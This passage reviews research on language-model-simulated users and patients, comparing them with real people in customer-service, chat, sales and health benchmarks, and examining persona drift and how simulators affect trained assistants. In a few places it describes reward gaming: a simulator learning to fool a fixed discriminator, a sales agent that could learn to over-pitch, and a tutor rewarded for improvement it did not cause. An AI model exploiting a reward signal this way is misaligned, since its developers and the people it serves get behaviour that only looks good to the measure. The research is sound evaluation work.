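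Adding a small amount of human data to the simulated population gave the best average scores in both kitchens. The advantage over training with the clone alone was not statistically significant in the harder kitchen (p = 0.43), so the evidence for the combined method is stronger in the other, Counter Circuit. Tests with a cloned human would again have been misleading. They showed no great advantage for the combined method, because an agent that trains with one clone learns to exploit habits which that clone shares with the one used in the test.

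Navigation research has no comparable test with people. *PopNavShift* (2026) checks how robots cope when the mix of pedestrians changes, but its pedestrians are synthetic, and their traits and movements don't come from the same real individuals. When its researchers changed the assumptions about how pedestrians move, the main pattern held, but some robots changed rank. An engineer could use such a test to find weaknesses, but should be wary of using it to choose between robots with similar scores.

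For physical care, the obvious next step is to train RIGID's discriminator on real patients, as its designers recommend. Ten minutes of recordings was enough for one simulated person and one task, so this need not require long recordings. But if the recordings came from only a few patients, the discriminator would learn to classify anyone who moves differently as unnatural, and the search would avoid simulating the kinds of people missing from the robot's training.

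## How LLM-simulated users are built and how they differ from people

Recordings of people talking to AI assistants are plentiful, unlike recordings of patients working with care robots. WildChat, a public collection, contains about a million real conversations with chatbots. Developers can build a simulated user by training a language model on the human side of such conversations. Most instead prompt an existing assistant model to play the user, which is easier and needs no human data.

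### Goal, persona, prompt and stopping rule

A simulated user starts with a goal. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, each task gives the simulated customer a written instruction, such as returning an air purifier that doesn't work well. The agent can't see this instruction and has to find out what the customer wants. Open-ended chat has no such instructions, so *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* uses a language model to summarise what each user in real WildChat conversations was trying to achieve.

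The developer may add a persona, such as an impatient person who expects short answers or a patient with a particular illness. The prompt combines the goal and persona with rules for playing the part. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) describes the rules in τ-bench, which require the model to reveal information gradually and not make things up.

The assistant and the simulated user then take turns. *MIMESIS* writes one exchange as

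yₜ ~ π( · | Hₜ),  xₜ₊₁ ~ u( · | c, Hₜ, yₜ),

where Hₜ is the conversation up to the user's latest message, yₜ is the assistant's reply and xₜ₊₁ is the user's next message. The sign ~ means that the model picks one of many messages it could write, with some more likely than others. The assistant's policy π depends only on the conversation, while the simulated user u also has c, the private goal and setting.

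Finally, the simulated user needs a rule for stopping. A τ-bench customer ends the conversation by writing a special marker, but only once the goal is met, so the rules don't allow it to leave because it has lost interest. Many simulators also limit the length of the conversation. The WildChat experiment allowed at most five messages from the user, which was enough for 91 per cent of the real conversations.

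A simulator trained on real users learns much of this behaviour from examples. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) introduced such models, called User LMs. A User LM learns to write the user's next message, whereas a chatbot usually learns to write the assistant's next reply.

Transcripts show what users wrote but not why they wrote it. *MIMESIS* therefore added conversations in which people also reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to the replies. Its simulated user writes a private thought before each message and was rewarded for 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, many of them awkward for an assistant to handle, such as gradually changing the requirements or refusing to clarify a request.

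### The User-Sim Index

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, which involved airline bookings and shop orders. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The people, recruited online, read the customer's instruction, played the part and rated the agent. Three separate groups of people covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much the groups differed from one another.

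The study's User-Sim Index averages six scores that run from 0 to 100. Four of them compare behaviour: style, how customers give information, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react to errors. Each of the four is an average over several measurable traits, and the score for one trait is

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

where M is the simulated customers' value and H is the human one. If 30 per cent of simulated messages and 10 per cent of human messages contain a polite phrase, the score is 100 × 20 / 40, or 50. A simulator with polite phrases in only 3.3 per cent of messages would also score 50, because the formula depends on the ratio between the two values and not on which is larger.

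The fifth score checks whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated customers as with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bins by difficulty and calculated the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) | p_sim(b) − p_human(b) |,

where n_b of the N tasks fall in bin b, and the two p's are the agent's success rates there. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent completes 90 per cent of them with simulated customers and 80 per cent with people. On the hard half it completes 60 and 40 per cent. The error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, which counts as 85 in the index. The sixth score measures how closely the simulated customers' ratings of the agent agree with people's.

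| Customer | Style | Information | Uncertainty | Reaction to errors | Agent's success | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| CoSER-8B | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 89.1 | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
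| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

The top row compares groups of people with one another, and the last three rows are models trained specifically to simulate people. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators, but even its style was far from human. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku scored 61.8.

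A high score on such an index doesn't guarantee a usable simulated customer. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as a different goal or an instruction to accept broken work. None of the faults reliably lowered the score on the behavioural part of the Sim2Real method. The test conversations were about building apps, games and documents, so the measure might do better in customer service, for which it was designed.

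### Excess cooperation and its effect on scores

In the τ-bench conversations, 29 per cent of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1 per cent of those from GPT-4o's simulated customers. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49 per cent of its messages, while people used them in about 15 per cent of theirs.

Simulated customers tend to give their information early, as in the air purifier task. When asked for details, the human customer gave only a name and postcode. The agent couldn't find the account, so the customer had to supply a user ID, and later wasn't sure which order was the right one. The exchange took eight turns. The customer simulated by GPT-4o explained everything in full sentences, confirmed the item and the refund method together, and finished in three turns.

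Simulated users also often reacted more mildly to errors. In an airline task, a person whose agent had pulled up the wrong reservation bluntly repeated that it was the wrong one. The GPT-4o customer apologised, then told the agent to add three bags to a booking that the agent had just explained was for a different trip.

These two conversations are chosen examples, and the broader evidence on how users react to errors is weaker. The researchers counted words expressing frustration, accusation or a change of plan in all messages, not only those that followed a mistake by the agent. GPT-4o changed plan in 19.1 per cent of messages, compared with 8.4 per cent for people, but some of those changes may have had nothing to do with errors.

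The agent performed better with most general-purpose simulators than with people, and *MIMESIS* reports a larger gap for newer models. An agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4 to 84.4 per cent of the time when three of these models played the customer, against 63.6 per cent with people. However, the earlier study reported the same figure for people with an agent based on GPT-5.2. If the *MIMESIS* team reused that figure, part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than an easier customer.

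*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer who relied on them would know least about how well the agent serves those groups.

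All these success rates come from an automatic check of whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the expected state. The human customers rated 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check as successful. Using a simulated customer's opinion instead would cause a different problem, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like than people did. Training on those ratings could reward an agent for conversations that people find robotic.

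Prompting a simulated user to behave more realistically did not reliably produce that behaviour. The researchers told GPT-5-mini, playing a customer, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, sound unsure at times and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human rate of 11 per cent. But uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human rate of 6 per cent, and emotional language became slightly rarer. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

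*AutoSim* (2026) reports that simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Its developers tried several new prompts, including one with examples of real, terse messages. The summary statistics improved, but a separate classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones.

### Customers who can say no

The study assigned its 451 participants their goals. Someone told to change a flight doesn't have to decide whether the change is worth the money, so the study can't show whether simulated customers make such decisions the way real customers do.

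Chen studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, all parents looking for a match for their child. The parents had to decide for themselves, and 793 of the conversations ended in a verified payment.

Chen truncated 374 of the conversations at up to three places each. A language model received the real conversation up to that place, along with facts about the family such as occupation and the child's age, and wrote the parent's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored on average 0.09 points higher than the real ones among parents who eventually paid, and 0.40 points higher among those who never did.

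The non-buyers resisted in 25.1 per cent of real messages but only 13.5 per cent of simulated ones. They weighed up the purchase in 21.9 per cent of real messages and 40.1 per cent of simulated ones. Where one real parent answered "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The simulated buyers were less accurate than their small average error suggests, since they also weighed up the purchase more often than real buyers did, in 46.6 per cent of messages compared with 33.7 per cent.

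Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested, impatient or perfunctory. This reduced the error for non-buyers to 0.10 but made simulated buyers 0.19 points too reluctant. The difference between the two groups hardly changed, and Chen concludes that the model had learned to act disengaged but not which users should be.

That conclusion may rest on a standard no simulator could meet. A parent's next message depends partly on how interested they privately are, which the model can't observe. Even if the simulated replies had the right proportions of keen and reluctant ones, they would seem too keen compared with real replies from parents who didn't go on to buy, and too reluctant compared with those from parents who did. The new instruction may therefore have fixed more of the problem than Chen acknowledges. The original error is harder to explain this way, because the simulated parents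 were then too keen on average.

The excess interest was greatest after a sales pitch, when 75 per cent of simulated parents considered buying, compared with 45 per cent of real ones. An agent rewarded for keeping simulated parents interested would probably learn to pitch too much, though Chen didn't train an agent to test this. The results also come from one unusual service, and language models did all the labelling.

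### The range of real users

The behavioural scores in the User-Sim Index compare averages. If one message in ten is impatient, the score for that trait is the same whether every customer is occasionally impatient or a tenth of them are impatient throughout. The second population could be much harder for an assistant to deal with.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tried to compare the whole range. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had each of 24 simulators pursue the same goals with a new assistant. A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, for example how they made requests and responded to answers. Software sorted similar descriptions into 500 clusters. If P gives the share of real conversations in each cluster and Q the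 share of simulated ones, the distance between them is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / M(c)] over all clusters c. The distance is zero if real and simulated users fall into every cluster equally often. Two sets of real users with similar goals were 0.028 apart in coding and 0.020 in writing. The closest simulators were 0.246 apart in coding and 0.411 in writing.

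Seven models appear in both this study and the τ-bench one:

| Simulator | User-Sim Index (higher is closer) | Distance in coding (lower is closer) | Distance in writing (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 0.343 | 0.537 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.6 | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 0.334 | 0.533 |
| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 0.349 | 0.411 |
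| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.247 | 0.531 |

The simulators' rankings in different settings have very little in common. HumanLM-opinion came last of all 31 simulators in customer service, but was almost as close to real users as any other model in coding. UserLM-8B was the closest to real users of all 24 in writing. A developer can't assume that a simulator will work well in one setting because it works well in another.

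Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simulator closest to real users in coding, was too friendly, thanked the assistant too often, and rarely sent the terse, commanding messages that some real users write. When Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, the distance from real users in coding fell slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226, which is still about eight times the distance between real users.

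### Why training on real users can lower the score

UserLM-8B scored low in customer service even though it was trained on real people's messages. The τ-bench researchers attribute this to difficulty in following instructions. A τ-bench customer has to keep to a particular name, order and set of conditions for a whole conversation, and a small model trained on casual chat may not do this consistently. UserLM-8B sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. It also included nearly twice as many names, numbers and other identifiers per message as people did.

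In the WildChat study, the simulated user had only a general goal, which suits a User LM better. Mehri and colleagues point out that the comparison also favoured UserLM-8B because its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

There is also evidence that such models expose weaknesses in assistants. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score in simulated coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent when a User LM played the user. They attribute the fall to the way real users phrase things, often putting little effort into each message. They also found that models that are better assistants are worse at simulating users.

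If an assistant scores lower with a simulated user, that doesn't by itself show that the simulated user is more realistic, because an assistant will also do badly with a user who is confused about the task. In τ-bench, the assistant succeeded less often with all four specially trained simulators than with people, which the researchers attribute to the simulators' poor role-playing. To tell realistic difficulty from confusion, an engineer needs to know how the same assistant does with people on the same tasks.

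*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) presents a newer model, UserLM-2.0, that aims to combine the two strengths. Part of its reward comes from a discriminator, which the developers retrain as the simulator improves because a simulator can learn to fool a fixed one while becoming less natural. Real conversations still score far better than UserLM-2.0 on the measures it was trained to improve. Its developers have only trained and tested it on ordinary chatbot conversations, so it may not solve the problem in customer service.

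### Persona drift

A simulated user can also gradually fall out of character. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four language models play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 messages, half from the student. After every four messages, four language models rated the student on 18 symptoms, giving a total score between 0 and 54. Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last.

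Leins and colleagues discuss two likely causes. As the conversation gets longer, the original persona description has less influence on what the model writes next. Training also makes models favour agreeable and socially expected replies, even when the persona is supposed to be distracted or difficult.

They tried three remedies, which slowed the decline but never stopped it:

| Remedy | Final rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
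|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder to stay in character | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full description repeated | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| New instruction about the behaviours that had changed | 18.9 | 87% |

The ranges cover two schedules, one fixed and one that intervened only when the rating had moved too far. Neither was clearly better overall.

The last remedy had an advantage in this test because another language model wrote each new instruction using the item-by-item symptom ratings, so the instructions targeted exactly what the judges would measure next. The test also had no real student for comparison. A real student might also show fewer symptoms as the talk moved from lessons to homework, so some of the decline could be natural.

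Drift matters less in a conversation with five user messages than in a long tutoring session. Suppose a tutor is rewarded when a distracted student becomes more focused. If the simulated student drifts towards ordinary behaviour anyway, the tutor will earn rewards for an improvement it didn't cause, and may learn nothing about helping a student who stays distracted.

### What assistants learn from simulated users

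An unrealistic simulated customer can distort a test without doing harm in training, as the street robot that learned from unresponsive pedestrians showed. To find out how simulated users affect what assistants learn, researchers have to train copies of the same assistant with different simulated users and then test each copy with real people.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* compared assistants whose training differed only in the simulated user. Every assistant started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and received its rewards from the same two language-model judges. In one case, a larger model played the user from a prompt. In another, the researchers first fine-tuned that model on messages from real WildChat users.

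They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants at once. The participants saw both replies side by side, chose the better one and continued from it for at least five turns.

| Assistant | Compared with | Share of choices won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user | Untrained assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
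| Trained with the fine-tuned user | Untrained assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | Trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that same user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one.

Testing each assistant with the other's simulated user revealed the problem without any human participants. With the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with the role-playing user scored 72.9, while the one trained with the fine-tuned user scored 82.5. The second assistant showed no such weakness in the reverse test, scoring 88.7 with the role-playing user, which it had not trained with. It also did best with another simulator trained on later WildChat conversations.

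The researchers argue that a role-playing model reacts predictably, so an assistant trained with it practises only a narrow range of conversations. The gap between the two assistants grew as conversations with the fine-tuned user went on, which fits this explanation. Participants often found the role-play-trained assistant stiff and too fond of bullet points. They described the other assistant as more natural and engaged, though some found it too long or too literary.

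More realistic role-playing did help in an automatic test called WildBench, which uses a checklist to judge replies to real WildChat requests:

| Simulated user in training | Checklist items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 51.1% |
| Role-playing from a prompt | 53.6% |
| Role-playing after a real opening message | 56.6% |
| Role-playing with varied personas | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% |

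Role-playing with a larger and newer model brought no significant gain, whereas a larger fine-tuned user raised the figure to 64.8 per cent. The fine-tuned users had an advantage on WildBench because it also draws on WildChat, although it uses conversations held out from the public collection. The human study is therefore stronger evidence, but it included only the simplest role-playing user. The improved versions might have done better with people too.

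The benefit also depended on the task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the one trained with the role-play user by 10 to 13 percentage points in creative writing, role-playing and editing. There was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, which depend less on understanding the user. People tested the assistant only on writing. All these results also come from a small assistant, so they may not apply to a large one that already handles conversation well.

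Other training experiments have relied on simulated tests or very few people. In *MIMESIS*, training with the learned user gave an average score 3.4 points higher than training with GPT-5.5 (29.5 against 26.1), but the tests used only simulated users. The team then had another model turn the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes for the agent, which raised the average to 31.1. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares assistants trained with prompted, fine-tuned and feedback-giving users, but a language model judged the results.

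*UserRL* (2025) tested its trained models with five doctoral students in computer science, who answered the models' questions in two games. The models tended to do better with the students than with simulated users. The students were told not to give away the answers but sometimes gave hints, which made them more cooperative than the simulated users. The test was too small, and too unlike ordinary use, to show which simulated user trains the better assistant.

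The evidence that simulated users are too cooperative is strongest in customer service, but the only sizeable test of how this affects a trained assistant used writing tasks. None of these experiments trained a customer-service agent with different simulated customers and then tested it with real ones.

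## LLM-simulated patients in health conversations

Medical schools have long trained students with actors who learn a patient's case and answer questions in character. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes these actors as highly realistic but costly to recruit and train. A language model can play the patient at any time, for students or for a medical AI assistant still in development.

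Simulated patients are useful because consultations are confidential, so researchers can rarely obtain recordings of them, and because rare conditions come up too seldom for practice. *GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the navigation researchers of the same names) is a test built from 2,428 visits to general practitioners (GPs), and specialties such as clinical genetics appear in it only once. A simulator can present that one case hundreds of times, in a different manner each time.

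Simulation also lets an assistant practise handling a crisis without endangering anyone. In *TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026), clinicians found that an untrained therapy chatbot failed to address a crisis or imminent risk in half of its conversations, so it would be irresponsible to let it practise on people who were thinking of suicide.

### From a medical record to a patient

To make a simulated patient, Chen and colleagues start with the anonymised record of a real GP visit. A language model sorts the record into fields such as age, symptoms and test results, and removes the diagnosis. The researchers then add a persona with four settings: personality (for example distrustful, overanxious or inclined to play down symptoms), command of the language, accuracy of memory, and confusion. There are 108 possible combinations. On average, the records list 4.9 symptoms but the opening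 complaint includes only 2.2, so the assistant has to ask about the rest.

Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, invented new medical histories instead. They wanted to test a chatbot that helps people with depression choose an antidepressant, and they had health records from 58,446 people with the condition. A typical record contains about 99 facts, far too many for one conversation. Their program starts with an age and a sex and adds facts that help predict whether an antidepressant will work. Before adding a fact v, it calculates a risk ratio with each fact s already in the profile,

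RR(s, v) = P(response | s and v) / P(response | s),

which compares how often the drug works for people with both facts and for everyone with s. The program rejects v if any ratio is below 1/1.5 or above 7. The finished profiles contain about eight facts each. Shawon and colleagues acknowledge that this screening may leave out illnesses that really do occur together.

When the chatbot asks a question, the language model playing the patient picks the relevant facts, rewords them to suit the patient's health literacy, and writes a reply. A patient with high literacy might report taking 20 milligrams of fluoxetine, while one with low literacy might mention a pill they take in the morning for their nerves. Simulated patients can also be cooperative, distracted or hostile.

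*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) also limits how candid simulated patients are. Its patients can have six kinds of communication problem, each with a severity from 0 to 4. One is stigma, which may lead a patient to deny drinking and admit it only after a sympathetic follow-up question. The others affect memory, health literacy, emotion, speaking style and reasoning. For example, a patient with a reasoning problem may have already settled on a diagnosis found online.

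Profiles for simulated therapy patients describe beliefs more than symptoms. One of Huang and colleagues' simulated patients believes he is unlovable, loses confidence in his projects and looks for approval on social media. The model is instructed to let these beliefs influence what it writes without stating them directly.

### Checks by clinicians and checks against the profile

Two senior physicians checked Chen and colleagues' simulated patients by reading 32 conversations, two from each of 16 assistants. They judged 96.9 per cent of the patients' messages consistent with the record and 93.8 per cent plausible for a real patient. They judged 28 of the 32 conversations (87.5 per cent) true to the persona. The physicians agreed closely with each other. Messages with no clinical content automatically counted as consistent, which raises the 96.9 per cent figure.

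An audit like this can detect messages that no patient would write, but is much less likely to reveal that the simulated patients are unrealistic as a group. If every simulated patient answered politely and in full sentences, a physician could reasonably accept each message, because some real patient might have written it.

Facts are easier to check on a large scale. Shawon and colleagues used a language model to check 8,210 medical statements from 500 conversations against the patients' profiles. It marked 96.6 per cent as accurate, 1.1 per cent as inaccurate and 2.3 per cent as unsupported by the profile. Distracted patients departed from their profiles most often, with 10 per cent of their statements unsupported.

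The researchers also planted 292 subtle errors, such as changing high blood pressure to slightly raised blood pressure. On these items, agreement between the two human annotators fell from 0.73 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the language model and the humans fell to 0.24. The check therefore detects invented illnesses well but may miss small changes to real ones, which could still matter for treatment.

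Huang and colleagues tested whether a reader could recognise the profile behind a conversation. One annotator read 40 conversations and chose from ten possible profiles for each. All 40 choices were correct, whereas about four would have been correct by chance. The profiles were clearly recognisable, but this does not show that the patients were realistic, because a patient who stated their deepest beliefs in every message would be the easiest to match, and few people do that in a first session.

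### Comparing simulated patients with people

In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared simulated depression patients with the people in 1,398 human conversations. They combined seven language models with two simulation methods to produce 14 kinds of simulated patient.

| Measure | People | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 18 | 64–319 |
| Words per sentence | 9 | 15–28 |
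| Messages with a language marker of depression | 34% | 50–93% |
| Such markers per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | 24 | 6–22 |
| Variation in vocabulary between patients (standard deviation) | 23.8 | 6.9–9.8 |

The markers include words such as "always" and "never", words for low mood, and hesitations. The simulated patients used a few in nearly every message, while people used them in fewer messages but more densely.

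Simulated patients also got better too quickly. At every point in the first 16 messages, more than 40 per cent of real people were still describing their problems without much insight. Most simulated patients had got past this stage by about the third message, and their mood was turning positive by the fourth. The therapist may be partly responsible, since the simulated patients talked to a language model and the real people talked to other people. Hoang and colleagues got similar results with a second language model as therapist, but both models may push patients towards solutions.

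The simulation method seemed to matter more than model size. With both methods, the patients played by gpt-oss-20b were closer to people than those played by the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Hoang and colleagues suspect that larger models are too coherent and self-aware, and so sound more like therapists than patients.

Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated patients. Their majority choice matched the benchmark's ranking in 91.7 per cent of cases, although the two patients in each pair were always at least four places apart in that ranking. They complained that the less convincing patients were too polished and suggested coping strategies too soon. They saw only the first three patient messages, so their agreement provides little evidence about how the patients changed later.

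Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues judged simulated patients against actors, using 21 transcripts (1,095 exchanges) of doctors interviewing the actors about breathing problems. They wrote a patient profile from each transcript, and ten language models then answered the same doctors' questions in the same order. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. Two models came close, GPT-4o with 11.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 13.2, but Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7. Developers can therefore avoid excessively long replies by choosing a suitable model and prompt.

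All ten models also used fewer interjections and fillers than the actors, kept closer to the doctor's question, and expressed more fear, disgust and sadness. Their share of neutral replies was 18 percentage points lower than the actors' 69 per cent. Neutral messages were also too rare in *PSI-Bench*, where the simulated patients wrote almost none after the first message, while 30 to 50 per cent of real people wrote one at any given point. An assistant that practises with such patients gets little experience of small talk or of answers that reveal nothing.

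The doctors in this comparison ask their next recorded question whatever the patient has just said, much as replayed pedestrians follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does. This makes the models easy to compare, but the comparison can't show how a simulated patient would affect a real consultation. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues also did not check their automatic measures against clinicians' judgements.

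### Why actors are an imperfect reference

An actor playing a patient isn't ill, has nothing to hide and doesn't have to live with the treatment. Medical schools train actors to be consistent so that every student meets much the same patient. A language model could imitate such an actor perfectly and still be more open about drinking than a real patient who fears being lectured. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues accept that actors are not a perfect standard, but use them because real conversations are hard to obtain.

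The human conversations in *PSI-Bench* have the same weakness. Hoang and colleagues describe them as acted or crowd-sourced. About two thirds are chats between crowd workers, one seeking support and the other giving it. People tend to write short messages in online chats, so some of the difference in length may come from the medium. The medium probably doesn't explain all of it, because the actors were brief in their interviews too.

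Still, comparisons with actors and crowd workers reveal faults that the other checks would probably miss. A simulated patient can repeat every fact in its profile correctly and still write 319 words where a person would write 18. Actors and crowd workers produce human language, with its hesitation and variety, but they are a better guide to how real patients talk than to what those patients conceal or how illness changes them.

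### Why a faithful profile can make an unrealistic patient

A patient's profile is a short written account, and people don't talk the way such accounts are written. Mansouri and colleagues found a small conflict between following the profile and talking naturally when they added a fact-checker to their simulator. The checker splits each draft reply into medical claims, looks up related medical terms, and compares the claims with the patient's record. If a claim fails, the simulator writes a new reply. For example, if the record mentions high blood pressure but not diabetes, the patient can talk about a blood pressure pill but not a diabetes pill.

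Without the checker, 24.2 per cent of replies contained invented facts. Instructions alone reduced this to 17.8 per cent, and the full checker to 6.7 per cent. The average realism rating fell slightly, from 4.18 to 4.05 out of 5. This trade-off is worthwhile for testing diagnosis, because an invented symptom could make the correct answer wrong.

But real patients also get facts wrong. Mansouri and colleagues cite research showing that people forget earlier symptoms, merge separate illnesses and remember events that never happened. In one study, people reported only 17.4 per cent of the strokes that brain scans had found. A checker that blocks every invented event therefore removes a kind of mistake that doctors have to deal with. The simulator can still make patients vague about dates or reluctant to mention a symptom, but it is designed to stop them from confidently describing something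 that isn't in the record.

Patient records are also incomplete. Most of the statements that Shawon and colleagues' annotators marked as unsupported were passing mentions of things like painkillers, vitamins or a headache. These count as errors because they aren't in the patient's profile, but a real patient could easily take ibuprofen that no doctor has recorded.

### How medical assistants cope with vague patients

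Mansouri and colleagues used their simulator to test seven language models as doctors on 300 cases. Each case had a clear version and one in which the patient had two mild to fairly severe communication problems.

| Model acting as doctor | Correct diagnosis, clear patients | Correct diagnosis, vague or mistaken patients | Increase in length of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 34.5% |
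| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 79.2% | 63.1% | 36.0% |
| Meditron-70B (medical) | 78.4% | 62.8% | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 64.2% | 41.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 55.1% |

Every model lost 15 to 25 percentage points, and extra medical training made little difference. In 44 per cent of the failures, the patient's digressions led the model towards the wrong illness. In another 38 per cent, the model did not ask what an everyday expression meant.

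These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current ones. The drop depends on how many problems the researchers gave each patient, and a single problem lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. Nobody measured how often real patients have each problem, so the results are best read as a stress test, not as a forecast of accuracy in a clinic. The test also included no human doctors, who would presumably do worse too when a patient withholds a key symptom.

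Chen and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 4.1 points when the models had to question the patient instead of receiving the same information at the start. This is a much smaller loss, but it measures only the effect of having to ask, because both conditions used the same mixture of personas.

The antidepressant chatbot translates what the patient says into standard medical terms and passes only its first choice of term to the program that recommends a drug. Shawon and colleagues found that this first choice was correct for 47.6 per cent of medical facts when patients had limited health literacy, 69.6 per cent when their literacy was adequate, and 81.9 per cent when it was high. The quality of the recommendations, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 with limited literacy to 0.73 with high literacy.

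All the literacy levels used the same 60 medical profiles, so the gap must come from how the simulated patients expressed themselves. This is strong evidence that the chatbot handles vague language badly, but weaker evidence of how badly it would serve real people with limited literacy, because the researchers told the model playing the patients to use slang, fragments and vague quantities, and have not yet compared the result with real patients. The weakness is worth fixing whatever its size, and the chatbot could start by asking for the name of a drug when a patient mentions only "the morning pill".

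### Training a therapy chatbot

Huang and colleagues trained a chatbot based on Qwen3-4B through about 17,900 conversations with simulated patients, each ten messages long. They expanded an existing set of 106 patient profiles to 13,093 and had a small language model play the patients. Another language model scored each conversation on nine skills from a scale that supervisors use to assess human therapists and deducted points for four kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as ignoring a crisis.

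Two clinicians then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. The average skill score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 out of 1, and the average rate of safety failures fell from 38 to 20 per cent. The rate of failures to address a crisis fell from 50 to 20 per cent, which is still far too high for unsupervised use. The two clinicians were co-authors of the study, but an outside clinician who rated 20 conversations also found a large gain.

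The chatbot also improved with two patient simulators it had not trained with, from 0.19 to 0.59 with one and from 0.16 to 0.62 with the other. So it had learned more than the quirks of one simulated patient. The researchers trained another copy of the chatbot to imitate therapists in human counselling transcripts, and it scored lower than the untrained chatbot. The language model that supplied the training rewards also scored these tests, which may favour the chatbot trained on those rewards.

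No one has checked these gains with real patients. Huang and colleagues used 133 sessions led by human therapists, but only to test whether the scoring model could tell good therapy from bad, and the chatbot took no part in them. They call these sessions real therapy, whereas Hoang and colleagues include the same collection among conversations they describe as acted or crowd-sourced.

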